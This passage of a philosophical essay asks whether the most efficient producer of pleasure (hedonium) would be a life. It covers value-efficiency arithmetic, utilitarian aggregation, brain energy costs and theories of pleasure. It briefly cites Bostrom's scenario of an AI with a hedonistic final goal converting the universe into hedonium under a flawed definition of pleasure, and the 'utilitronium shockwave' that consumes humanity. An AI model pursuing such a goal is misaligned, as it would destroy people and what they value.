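# Hedonium: whether the cheapest way to produce pleasure would be a life

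## What hedonium is and where the idea comes from

Hedonium is hypothetical matter organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Philosophers use the idea to ask what someone should build to turn a fixed supply of energy, such as the whole output of a star, into as much pleasure as possible. One option is happy people, or computer simulations of happy people, with friends and plenty to do. But they would also use energy to remember, perceive, plan and move around. If pleasure can occur without these activities, the same energy would produce more of it in something much smaller, perhaps a single delightful moment that runs over and over, or a mind with no memory, senses or company.

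The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth posed a similar problem in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Someone has a fixed amount of fuel and a set of engines, and wants to get as much energy from them as possible. One engine is more efficient than another if it yields more total energy whenever the two burn equal amounts of fuel. Edgeworth asked whether the more efficient engines should always get more of the fuel.

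Splitting fuel between two engines can yield more energy than giving it all to the engine that does better at every equal level of fuel. Suppose engine A yields 10 units of energy from its first unit of fuel and 1 from each unit after that, while engine B yields 5 from each of its first two units and 1 from the third. A yields more than B from one unit of fuel (10 against 5), from two (11 against 10) and from three (12 against 11). But the best way to use three units is to give one to A and two to B, for a total of 20.

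Edgeworth used the engines to illustrate how a utilitarian should share out means among people who differ in their capacity for happiness. In his problem the engines already exist, but the builder of hedonium gets to design them. The builder would do better to leave out B and make three copies of A, giving each one unit for a total of 30. This ignores the resources needed to make the engines and assumes that a third copy counts for as much as the first. The builder therefore looks for the design with the highest value-efficiency, which is the value produced divided by the resources used, and makes as many copies of it as the available resources allow.

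### What the builder is adding up

Whether hedonium would be worth having depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers usually group the answers into three kinds. Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure makes a life go well and only pain makes it go badly. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well so far as people get what they want, even if they feel nothing when they get it. If a novelist wants her books to have lasting readers, her life goes better if they do, even if she never finds out. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure, are good in themselves for people, even for someone who doesn't want them. Hedonium is meant to produce what hedonists value. People who hold either of the other two views can agree that it would contain an enormous amount of pleasure and still doubt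 that it would be doing very well.

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as uncontroversial that pleasures and pains are mental states or events, and that subjects capable of mental states have them. Pleasure therefore can't exist without a subject to feel it, so hedonium must contain at least one. But that subject might last for only a second and be able to do nothing except enjoy it, and few people would call that a life.

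The builder also needs a rule for adding up well-being. On the total view, an outcome is better exactly when its sum of well-being is greater, so a new happy being improves the world just as much as the same quantity of extra happiness for someone already here. This is why the view favours production on a large scale. If nobody else existed, someone who cared only about average well-being would see no gain in adding a second copy of a blissful mind to the first. Edgeworth gave a hedonist version of the total view. He measured utility in three dimensions: intensity, time and number. His unit of intensity was the smallest increase a person can notice, and one individual feeling one unit of intensity for one unit of time counted as one unit of utility. The utilitarian's aim, on his account, is the greatest sum of pleasure through all time and over all sentience.

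The total view adds up well-being, but it does not settle which things have the well-being being added. These things, called value-bearers, might be whole lives, single experiences or events of some other sort. If they are experiences, then one person's week of steady pleasure is worth as much as the pleasure of 10,080 separate beings who each exist for only one equally pleasant minute, since a week has 10,080 minutes. If they are lives, the comparison is much less clear, because it isn't obvious that a being that exists for a minute has a life to evaluate. Much of the disagreement about hedonium stems from disagreement about what the value-bearers are.

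Edgeworth took the link with physics quite literally. He supposed that pleasure accompanies a form of energy in the nervous system, which he distinguished from the energy of the limbs and from any nervous energy that makes consciousness more intense without making it more pleasant. Physical systems move so that certain quantities reach a maximum, and he thought souls may likewise be realising "the maximum energy of pleasure". His physiology was guesswork, but the distinction is still suggestive, because a designer of hedonium would want to use energy only for pleasure.

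Nearly everyone who writes about hedonium also assumes that digital minds are possible, meaning conscious minds that run as computations on artificial hardware. This assumption rests on the thesis that the right computation is enough for experience, whatever material carries it out. If the thesis is true, a designer can edit a mind the way programmers edit software and run it on whatever hardware uses the least energy. The philosopher David Pearce rejects the thesis. In Pearce and Joy's interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), he argues that a digital computer could at most be a collection of separate specks of experience, and that no program, however fast or complex, would join them into one subject who feels anything as a whole. Pearce calls this a minority view. He also thinks that pleasure and pain depend on special properties of carbon and liquid water, so if he is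 right, any hedonium would have to be closer to living tissue than to a computer.

### Computronium, utilitronium, hedonium

Computronium, a blend of "computer" and "neutronium", is the oldest of the "-onium" words in this area. Wiktionary's entry for *computronium* quotes a 1990 report in which Tommaso Toffoli, a researcher at MIT, applied the word to a machine called CAM-8, meaning a flexible material that can mimic any other. By 1992 his colleague Norman Margolus was using it for the end point of a process that refines the computing power latent in the laws of physics until nothing else remains. In this second sense, which is the one used here, computronium is matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible, whatever the computation.

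There may be no such material. Futurismic's *computronium unobtainium* (2011) quotes a writer who objected that the best arrangement of computing elements varies from task to task. (Futurismic replied that she had the definition wrong.) The objection matters little for hedonium, because the builder has only one task and could use hardware that was superb at producing pleasure and useless for everything else.

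Utilitronium is matter optimised for utility, so what it is made of depends on whose utility is being optimised. For a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips, as Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* points out. For a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences, it would be whatever satisfies the most of them. For a hedonistic utilitarian it is hedonium, and many writers treat the two words as synonyms. The Alignment Forum entry adds that for more complex values, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best. That doesn't seem to follow, because complex values might call for a complicated unit, such as a town full of people, and still give no reason to make the next town any different. Whether they give such a reason depends on what one thinks of a future made almost entirely of identical copies.

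Pearce is the writer most closely associated with the "utilitronium shockwave", though it is unclear who coined the phrase. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong (2010), created that June, already linked to it. Pearce explains the idea in his *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, from before 2014. A consistent classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, seems to have a duty to convert all reachable matter and energy into utilitronium. Self-copying probes would spread the conversion at close to the speed of light, through the galaxy and then the local cluster of galaxies, until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. Human beings, their memories and their civilisation would also be raw material.

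Pearce does not recommend this. He is a negative utilitarian, who believes moral duty is complete once suffering has gone, and he brings up the shockwave partly as a retort to critics who accuse negative utilitarians of wanting to destroy the world. He wants a civilisation of "gradients of intelligent bliss", in which minds always feel wonderful, but more so at some times than at others, so that the differences can still guide them. A mind that felt maximal reward whatever happened would have nothing to guide its behaviour. He argues that it could not be intelligent or look after itself or anything else.

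This objection to hedonium is limited, because it shows only that uniformly blissful matter would be bad at maintaining and directing itself. A builder could leave those jobs to machinery that feels nothing, so that the blissful matter needed no intelligence, and count the machinery among the resources used. Pearce suggests a similar compromise, in which blissful intelligent minds keep one region for themselves and utilitronium fills the rest of the reachable universe. He also acknowledges that people's reactions are inconsistent. Most people find the prospect of utilitronium cold, and he suspects that they dread the loss of self, yet hardly anyone complains that sexual ecstasy lasts too long because they lose their sense of who they are.

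The word "hedonium" itself arrived in March 2012, in a blog post by Carl Shulman. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, defined it as computronium optimised to produce the maximum pleasure per unit of energy, and defined dolorium as its counterpart for pain. His starting point was that life on Earth makes very poor use of the energy available. The Sun puts out many times more energy than all living things use, and efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems for far less than the animals need. On some views of what matters about pleasure, designers could then go further and trim the software until it had just the right features. If a civilisation that had spread across the galaxy spent even a modest share of its resources in this way, every human and animal life on Earth would be a rounding error in a hedonistic utilitarian's total. That total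 would come, roughly, to

net pleasure ≈ (amount of hedonium × H) − (amount of dolorium × D),

where H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule and D the pain that dolorium yields per joule. Shulman's default guess was that the two are equal. He measured H in hedons, units of pleasure for which, as Alignment Forum's *Hedon* notes, no standard metric exists.

One commenter under the post doubted that there would ever be much of either substance, because in an uncoordinated competition to colonize the galaxy, things that use their energy to reproduce will crowd out things that use it for bliss. That may be a good forecast, but it doesn't affect what the best design would be if somebody did want to build hedonium.

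Shulman defines hedonium by what it does and leaves its form open. He allowed that pleasure might involve conscious reflection, memory and links to decision-making, in which case hedonium would need them too. Others define it less carefully. LessWrong editors were discussing the same thing under the name "orgasmium" by January 2011, and the site's entry for hedonium describes a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. Anyone who starts from that description has already assumed that the most efficient way to produce pleasure is not a life. Pearce often pictures utilitronium as uniform too, but he concedes that its homogeneity "remains to be shown".

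Hedonium differs from wireheading, which directly stimulates the pleasure system of a being that already exists. The term "wireheading" comes from science fiction, and Larry Niven's stories made it familiar from 1969 onwards, but the science is older. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and found that the animals would work to receive the current. In later experiments, as Pearce tells Joy, starving rats that refused to cross an electrified grid for food would cross it to stimulate themselves. A wirehead still has a body to feed and a brain that mostly does other things, which a builder of hedonium would consider wasteful. The builder starts from nothing, so there is no patient whose earlier life, plans or consent could matter.

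### A goal and a warning

Most readers who know the word probably learned it from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines much more intelligent than people. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is hedonism and which therefore wants to fill the universe with hedonium, which he defines as matter in the best configuration for generating pleasurable experience. The AI builds computronium, runs euphoric digital minds on it, and saves resources by leaving out every mental faculty that pleasure does not strictly require. Its shortcuts are safe only "according to its definition of pleasure", so a mistake in that definition could leave the project with none of the value it was supposed to create. Bostrom's definition doesn't require computation, as Shulman's does, so hedonium in Bostrom's sense could still exist if Pearce is right about digital computers,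 though hedonium in Shulman's sense could not.

Many writers use hedonium as a warning. They argue, roughly, that if happiness were all that mattered, a universe of hedonium would be the best possible outcome, and since it plainly would not be, happiness is not all that matters. Others agree with the first premise and welcome such a universe. Pearce, advertising a talk on the shockwave, asked whether it was the ultimate in effective altruism or a *reductio ad absurdum* of classical utilitarianism, and said that people should explore the implications even if they end up rejecting them.

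Both sides tend to picture hedonium as a featureless expanse of bliss, and the argument from its awfulness depends on that picture being accurate. If the most efficient source of pleasure turned out to be billions of people deep in conversation, hedonium would be much harder to find awful, and it would lose most of its use as a counterexample. The builder has two candidates to compare. One is a great many lives whose pleasures come from what the beings who live them remember, hope for and do together, either because pleasure needs such things or because producing it takes fewer resources with them. The other is something less than a life, such as a stripped-down mind that keeps only the processes needed for pleasure, or one good moment repeated over and over.

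## The argument that the most efficient pleasure would not be a life

The case for building something less than a life has five premises:

1. Only pleasure makes an outcome better, and only pain makes it worse.
2. Amounts of pleasure add up, so a larger total is always better.
3. The resources for producing pleasure are finite.
4. Designs differ in how much pleasure they yield per unit of resources, and a builder can copy the best one.
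5. Evolution shaped human-like lives for reproduction, not for pleasure.

The conclusion is that the best design is unlikely to be a life.

The premises that only pleasure counts and that amounts of it add up are claims about value. Someone who rejects either can reject the argument, whatever engineers discover. The other three premises are factual claims. Hardly anyone would dispute that resources are finite, although it can matter which runs out first. A very slow computer might use little energy but a lot of matter, so the design that yields the most pleasure per joule need not yield the most per kilogram. The simplest way to handle this is to give each design a single score for the resources it uses, with scarcer resources weighted more heavily.

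The claim about evolution is plausible too. Pleasure that never faded would be a poor guide to action, as Pearce's objection to uniform bliss implies, so natural selection would have favored brief pleasure. Shulman contrasts this with hedonium, where pleasure can stay at its maximum because it no longer has to "solve a control problem for a reproduction machine".

However, this premise is only about lives like ours, so it doesn't by itself support a conclusion about lives of every kind. Someone could accept all five premises and still expect the best design to be a very strange life, such as that of a mind that spends a million years among friends. The argument also needs some reason to think that pleasure can exist without the things that make up a life, and that leaving them out saves enough resources to be worthwhile.

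### When it pays to remove part of a mind

Suppose a design produces an amount of pleasure h at a cost c, so that its value-efficiency is h/c. The builder removes a part, which loses a fraction p of the pleasure and saves a fraction s of the cost. The new value-efficiency is

(1 − p)h / (1 − s)c,

and this is greater than h/c exactly when p is less than s. In other words, removal pays when the fraction of pleasure lost is smaller than the fraction of cost saved. If all the pleasure depends on some part, then p is 1 and the part has to stay, however expensive it is. If a part contributes no pleasure at all, removing it multiplies value-efficiency by 1/(1 − s), so getting rid of a useless tenth of the cost gains about 11%.

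For example, imagine a simulated person who gets 100 units of pleasure a day from 100 units of energy. Detailed eyesight uses 30 units of energy and gives her 10 units of pleasure. Music uses 10 and gives her 15. Looking forward to things gives her another 25 and requires both memory and imagination, which use 20 each. The rest of her mind uses 20 and gives her 50. These numbers are only illustrative.

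| What the builder removes | Pleasure | Cost | Pleasure per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Detailed eyesight | 90 | 70 | 1.29 |
| Music | 85 | 90 | 0.94 |
| Memory only | 75 | 80 | 0.94 |
| Imagination only | 75 | 80 | 0.94 |
| Memory and imagination | 75 | 60 | 1.25 |

Removing eyesight improves the design, but removing music does not. Removing either memory or imagination alone makes it worse, but removing both makes it better. A builder who tested one part at a time would therefore keep both and miss the improvement.

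The case for keeping music also weakens as other faculties are removed. Once the builder has removed eyesight, memory and imagination, the design yields 65 units of pleasure for 30 of energy, or 2.17 per unit. Music now accounts for 23% of the pleasure and 33% of the energy, so removing it now raises the figure to 2.5. A part is worth keeping only if it yields more pleasure per unit of energy than the design as a whole, and every successful removal raises that standard. A builder who starts with a person may therefore end up with very little of her, even if many of her faculties looked worth keeping at the start.

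The same rule can also justify adding a faculty. If a new faculty would yield more than 2.5 units of pleasure per unit of energy, perhaps because it makes everything else more enjoyable, adding it would make the stripped-down mind more efficient.

### Loops, moments and castaways

People who like the idea of a universe full of happy simulations usually picture something like human society, in which people meet, learn skills, make art and pursue goals. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that utilitarians who care only about pleasure have no grounds to assume this, because what they should want to simulate depends on what turns out to take little computation.

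One of the essay's examples is a man who is about to propose to his girlfriend. The builder simulates his state of mind and then his experience of hearing her say yes, and repeats the same moment over and over. This would probably take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship every time.

How much computation the builder saves depends partly on how the builder produces the man's state of mind. The builder may be able to write it directly, including the false memories. If not, the builder has to simulate the relationship once and store the result, but this adds little to the total if the proposal is repeated enough times. Suppose the relationship lasts three years and the proposal one minute. Three years contain about 1.58 million minutes, so simulating the relationship takes as much computation as 1.58 million proposals. After a billion proposals, it makes up less than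 0.2% of the total computation.

The man in the loop still has a complete human mind, with memories of his girlfriend and hopes for their marriage. The builder has only chosen his best minute and left out the rest of his life. If every minute takes the same energy to run and repeats count in full, value-efficiency rises by the ratio of the pleasure in that minute to the pleasure in his average minute. A human brain probably uses about as much energy in a minute of joy as in a minute of boredom. *The restless brain* (2015), a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, reports that changes in brain activity often add less than 5% to the energy the brain uses at rest.

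The essay also describes simulated beings that each exist only for a single moment of pleasure. The best thing to simulate might be an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. Such a creature would need no plans or lasting memories.

Momentary minds might still not be the most efficient option, because starting a mind may itself use resources. Suppose it takes 5 units of resources to start a mind, 10 units a second to run it, and another 2 units a second to give it a memory that connects one second with the next. Making a new mind every second uses 15 units a second, while a mind that lasts for 100 seconds and remembers them uses an average of only 12.05. If memory takes 6 units a second, the lasting mind uses 16.05, more than the momentary ones. But a mind that lasts for 100 seconds and remembers nothing uses 10.05, less than either. The resources needed to start a mind are therefore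 a reason to make experiences long, but not much reason to connect them into lives.

Simulating people who interact could also take a lot of computing power. The essay compares simulated societies with the online game *World of Warcraft*. A hundred players who are far apart each need only a connection to the server, but when they gather in one place, every player's computer also has to keep track of what all the others are doing. The number of possible pairs among n players is n(n − 1)/2, which is 4,950 for 100 players and 499,500 for 1,000. Simulated people would face a similar problem because each would have to form some picture of the others. A simulated Robinson Crusoe would only have to represent simpler things, like trees and rocks. The same computing power might therefore support far more castaways than members of a society, and produce more pleasure even if each castaway were less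 happy.

Counting every possible pair overstates the resources friendship needs, though, because nobody needs to know everybody. If each of 1,000 people has ten friends, there are only 5,000 links, about 1% of the possible number. Doubling the population then doubles the number of links, so the resources needed for company stay the same per person. Suppose running a castaway takes 100 units of resources and each friendship adds 2 units for each friend. Ten friends raise the resources needed per person by 20%, so company produces more pleasure per unit if it makes people more than 20% happier. Running the friends adds no further overhead, because their pleasure counts too.

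According to the essay, there is little reason to think that castaways would be less happy, because designers could basically shape what simulated beings enjoy "at will". This matters much more than the number of pairs. If a designer can give a castaway all the pleasure of friendship without any friends, removing company loses no pleasure and saves resources, even if company uses very few. If this works for friendship, it may well work for music and memory too.

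### Counting lives

As an example of someone who pictures the future in terms of happy lives, the forum essay picks Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what is at stake while the stars shine on empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each of them, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. That gives

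10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds running at the same time. If each lives for about a century, then every century of delay in colonising the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. Even if simulation is impossible and each star supports only ten billion biological people, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom used these numbers to argue that utilitarians should care more about whether colonisation happens than about how soon. Reducing the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes by one percentage point would be worth delaying colonisation by over ten million years.

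Bostrom sometimes describes the utilitarian's aim as creating as many worthwhile lives as possible and sometimes as maximising total well-being. The essay objects that these aims differ if something other than a life can contain pleasure. This is correct, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which needs only a lower bound on what is at stake. If there is a better use for a star than running 10²⁵ human minds on it, then even more depends on whether anyone gets the chance to use it. But his calculation can't show that a utilitarian's ideal future would have people in it.

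Bostrom also thought that simulating a brain along with surroundings detailed enough to seem real would take "not much more" computing than simulating the brain alone. If so, removing the surroundings would save little. If they take up 5% of the computing, removing them improves value-efficiency by only about 5% at best, even if the person enjoys herself just as much without them. Any large saving would have to come from changing the mind itself.

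### What a mind costs to run

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). By the removal rule, a builder who could discard the rest of the body without losing any pleasure would get up to five times as much pleasure per joule, or somewhat less after counting the energy used by the machinery that keeps the brain alive.

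The brain uses about 10 to 20 watts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts about how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He measured computing in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Estimates based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹.

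On present hardware, adding two numbers takes far less energy than fetching them from memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites about 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for the addition and 1.3 nanojoules for the fetching, roughly 64,000 times as much. At these rates, 10¹⁵ additions a second would use 20 watts, about the same as a brain, but fetching the numbers from memory every time would use another 1.3 million watts. Communication also uses more energy than computation in the brain. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, computation uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5. This is some evidence in favour of small designs, because a compact mind with very little to look up could avoid much of this energy use.

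Physics also sets a minimum price for erasing information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Colder hardware would do better, since the minimum is proportional to temperature. In theory, a computer can avoid most of this cost by keeping enough information to run its calculations backwards, because it then erases hardly anything.

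Researchers disagree widely about how close the brain comes to the physical limits of energy efficiency. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026) models it as using about 3 watts for computing and communication, against a Landauer minimum of 2.37 watts, which would make it 79% efficient. The study of cortical communication finds a hundred-million-fold gap between the actual and ideal efficiency of neural computation. Estimates can differ this much because it isn't obvious what should count as one step of a brain's computation.

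None of these figures shows how much energy or computation pleasure requires. Carlsmith's estimates are for performing tasks, which a machine might do without feeling anything, and they aren't meant as minimums even for that. They also cover the whole brain, whereas a builder needs to know what share of the resources each faculty uses and how much pleasure depends on it. Brain scans can't easily supply this. The extra energy a brain uses during a pleasant episode is not all the energy the episode requires, since the episode may also depend on the much larger amount of activity that goes on all the time. To get a minimum from Landauer's principle, someone would have to work out how many bits a second of pleasure must erase, if any.

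Many hardware improvements would not help the builder choose, either. If a colder computer runs every program on a hundredth of the energy, a happy society and a looped butterfly both become a hundred times more efficient, and whichever produced more pleasure per unit of energy before still does.

### One arrangement, many times over

We may be able to say what a builder should do with the best design without knowing what that design is. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses views on which the most value anyone can achieve is proportional to the resources they have. The total view is the standard example. On these linear views, resources are separable at large enough scales, so if someone divided the universe into big parcels, each parcel would contribute to the total independently of what was in the others.

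Suppose two equal parcels contain different things and one is more valuable. Replacing the contents of the worse parcel with a copy of the better one increases the total value, because the parcels are independent and the change doesn't reduce value elsewhere. The builder can repeat this until every parcel contains the same thing. Two different arrangements might be equally valuable, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think an exact tie is unlikely. So the best future contains as many copies as possible of the single most value-efficient arrangement.

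This argument leaves open how large the arrangement would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it could be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief and simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Separability applies only between parcels, so the things inside a parcel can depend on each other to any degree. If people got the most pleasure per unit of resources by living on a planet with a billion others, then on the linear view it would be best to make as many of those planets as possible. Specialisation and trade can also make a big civilisation more productive than several small ones, though Forethought's essay assumes that these advantages level off at a large enough scale.

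Choosing the wrong arrangement could lose most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, partly because the best human experiences seem so much better than ordinary ones, and think most possible uses are worth essentially nothing. Our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. But a society of free and happy people that filled all of them might also miss most of the available value, because if only conscious experience matters, the resources that supported their friendships and achievements could have produced far more value in "happiness machines".

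Finding the single best arrangement matters less if value has an upper limit. Someone with this view can make up for an inefficient design by using more resources, and might be content with ordinary happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that a classical utilitarian could face diminishing returns if it might be possible to create infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less to the chance of success. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this future would still have to aim at something very specific, which would not obviously be happy lives.

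### Would the best design be tiny?

The forum essay says it would be "shocking if evolution had accidentally hit upon" the best way to produce pleasure. That seems right, unless pleasure requires something very like a human life. But it shows only that the best design is probably different from us, not that it is smaller.

In a comment under the essay, a hedonistic utilitarian expects the best design to be a larger mind. The commenter thinks a mind's capacity for pleasure grows faster than the computing power it uses, and pictures a future of growing, interconnected minds with immensely rich experiences. Even a small difference between the two growth rates would matter a great deal. If pleasure grows as computing power to the power of 1.1, a mind that uses a thousand times as much computing power produces about twice as much pleasure per unit of it. If the exponent is 0.9, it produces about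 half as much. We can't tell which exponent is right from the fact that evolution didn't optimize for pleasure.

Evolution gives some reason to expect that a mind could run on less energy if it did less. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) argue in *The metabolic costs of cognition* that brain systems produce complex and adaptive behaviour with as little energy as they can, although human energy use is still high because the balance favours complex behaviour. If they are right, a builder working with living tissue can't expect to make the same mind with much less energy, so the savings would have to come from removing functions. There may be many to remove, since much of what a brain does is for finding food, avoiding danger and dealing with rivals, and a creature that a machine kept safe would need none of this.

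The effect on pleasure is harder to predict. If evolution has kept our pleasures well below the possible maximum, a designer could improve on a human life by increasing them. If the simulated person who gets 100 units of pleasure from 100 units of energy were redesigned to get 1,000 units of pleasure while still using 100 units of energy, she would be ten times as efficient and would still have her friends, memories and plans.

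Whether she keeps her music, friends and memories depends on how the designer increased her pleasure. If the designer made everything she enjoys ten times as enjoyable, music now gives her 150 units of pleasure. That is still 15% of her pleasure for 10% of the resources she uses, so removing music from her otherwise complete mind would still be a mistake. But if the designer gave her an extra 900 units that she feels whatever she is doing, music still gives her only 15 units. It then provides 1.5% of her pleasure for 10% of the resources, so the builder should remove it. The same would apply to her friends and memories, unless she needed them to feel the extra pleasure.

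## How much of a mind pleasure needs

Whether the redesigned person needs her friends and memories depends on what pleasure requires. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists shortcuts an AI might take when making hedonium. The AI might simulate only a brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, language and executive function, which includes planning and self-control. It might also simulate minds coarsely, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, or let several minds share most of their machinery.

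A builder could try to run a complete human mind with fewer resources by using coarse simulation, lookup tables or shared machinery. Leaving out faculties, by contrast, changes the kind of mind being run. That mind can still feel pleasure only if pleasure doesn't require the missing faculties, and philosophers disagree about what pleasure is.

### What the theories of pleasure require

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) distinguishes sensory pleasure from propositional pleasure. Sensory pleasures are pleasant experiences, like the taste of chocolate cake. Propositional pleasure is being pleased that something is true, for example that a shop is open. Someone who is pleased that the shop is open may feel no particular pleasant sensation, but she does need to know what a shop is.

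The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a man called Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet, gets it, and enjoys it for the rest of his life without ever feeling any sensory pleasure. Hedonists who think Stoicus had a good life are counting propositional pleasure, which is pleasure taken in a fact, so anyone building hedonium to their standard would need minds that can represent facts. Those facts could be very dull. If being pleased that two and two make four is worth as much as being equally pleased that one's daughter has recovered, the builder will choose the arithmetic because it needs a simpler mind.

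Most people who imagine hedonium have sensory pleasure in mind. Of the theories of pleasure, the distinctive feeling theory probably allows the smallest mind. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble 2013) argues that an experience is pleasant just when it contains a certain kind of feeling. Bramble thinks this feeling comes in tiny bits scattered throughout a person's experience, often too faint to pick out easily. If those bits can exist on their own, the smallest mind that could feel pleasure would have this one feeling and nothing else. But the theory only covers what makes an experience pleasant, so someone could accept it and still doubt that the feeling ever occurs outside a larger experience.

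The mind might not even need to notice its pleasure. Bramble (2020) argues in *Unknown pleasures* that people can have pleasures they are entirely unaware of at the time. If he is right, someone building hedonium can leave out self-awareness too.

Shelly Kagan suggested instead that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness. Philosophers call this dimension hedonic tone. No sound consists of loudness alone, so on this theory the builder has to supply an experience for the tone to belong to. A very plain experience might be enough, since a single note on a trumpet can be louder than a string quartet. The mind wouldn't need working senses. People see and hear things in dreams, so a builder could produce a sensation of warmth directly and leave out everything that normally connects it with the world.

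Most philosophers of well-being prefer attitudinal theories, on which a sensation is pleasant because of its subject's attitude towards it. These theories are attractive mainly because pleasures seem to have little in common. It is hard to find one feeling that a hot bath shares with a finished crossword, but people want both experiences. Anyone building hedonium who accepts an attitudinal theory must supply both a sensation and a subject who likes or wants it.

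How much more of a mind this requires depends on the attitude. Richard Brandt held that the subject must want the experience to continue, which seems to require at least some sense of time. Chris Heathwood holds that the subject must desire the experience for its own sake, and that desire can be directed at the experience without a description of it. A newborn baby could perhaps want *this* without having any concept of warmth or milk.

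Timothy Schroeder's theory requires more of a mind. He thinks pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall, so the subject needs desires and some way of tracking their satisfaction. Representations can be false, though, so a builder might make the mind always represent an increase without satisfying any desires. It isn't clear that this would work, because a signal that never changes might no longer represent anything, just as a fuel gauge stuck on full doesn't indicate how much fuel is in the tank.

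On Robert Stalnaker's account, people want something if they are inclined to do whatever would probably achieve it if their beliefs were true. A mind would then have to be able to act in order to want anything, so the builder would have to keep a little executive function. The action might be tiny, such as keeping its attention on the warmth. Another theory is that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when the thing wanted seems to be the case. A builder can't combine this theory with one that defines pleasure in terms of desire, because the definitions would be circular.

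Bramble's unnoticed pleasures are a problem for attitudinal theories, because it is hard to see how someone could want a sensation without being aware of it. Heathwood and Feldman have given very different replies, and Bramble thinks both fail.

None of these theories of sensory pleasure requires language, a remembered past or other people, so a builder might be able to produce pleasure by making something less than a life. But the theories only cover what pleasure consists in, and a brain might need a lot of machinery to produce even a very simple feeling.

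### Which reward circuitry?

*Can they Feel?*, an article about conscious patients who can't communicate, explains that reward involves at least three processes in the brain. Liking is the pleasure itself, wanting is the motivation to get a reward, and learning connects the reward with whatever predicts it.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge 2018) describes how experiments convinced the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that liking and wanting don't always go together. In the 1980s most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, and he expected to confirm this. His team measured liking by watching rats' faces. Rats, apes and human babies all make rhythmic tongue movements when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. When the researchers destroyed nearly all of a rat's dopamine, it no longer wanted to eat, but it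 reacted to sweetness exactly as before. When they used an electrode to promote dopamine release, rats wanted to eat much more but didn't like the food any better.

Later studies of people gave similar results. Drugs that block dopamine receptors made people want food, cocaine or heroin less without reducing the pleasure they reported from them. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, did not increase people's ratings of pleasure. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and 15% or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. They don't seem to enjoy these activities any more than they did before.

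Pleasure seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids, chemicals similar to morphine. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger gave people naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of rewards such as money (*Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, 2018). Naloxone reduced people's pleasure in the pictures more than in the symbols. It also reduced activity in several of the brain's reward areas when the reward arrived, but not while people were waiting for it.

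Telling a builder to keep the "reward circuitry" is therefore dangerously vague. A builder who kept the dopamine system and removed the opioid system might fill a galaxy with creatures that crave things without enjoying them. The mistake would also be hard to detect from behaviour, because a creature that craves something works for it just as hard as one that enjoys it.

These findings are also a problem for the simplest desire theories. If wanting a sensation were enough to make it pleasant, and the dopamine system produced the relevant kind of wanting, stimulating that system should have made food more pleasant. Defenders can reply that the rats wanted to get more food, whereas pleasure depends on wanting the present sensation for its own sake. Heathwood also distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely appealing, and a compulsive gambler may have only the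 disposition. Both replies seem reasonable to me, but they require the builder to find a kind of desire that neuroscientists have not yet located.

### Small sites, large networks

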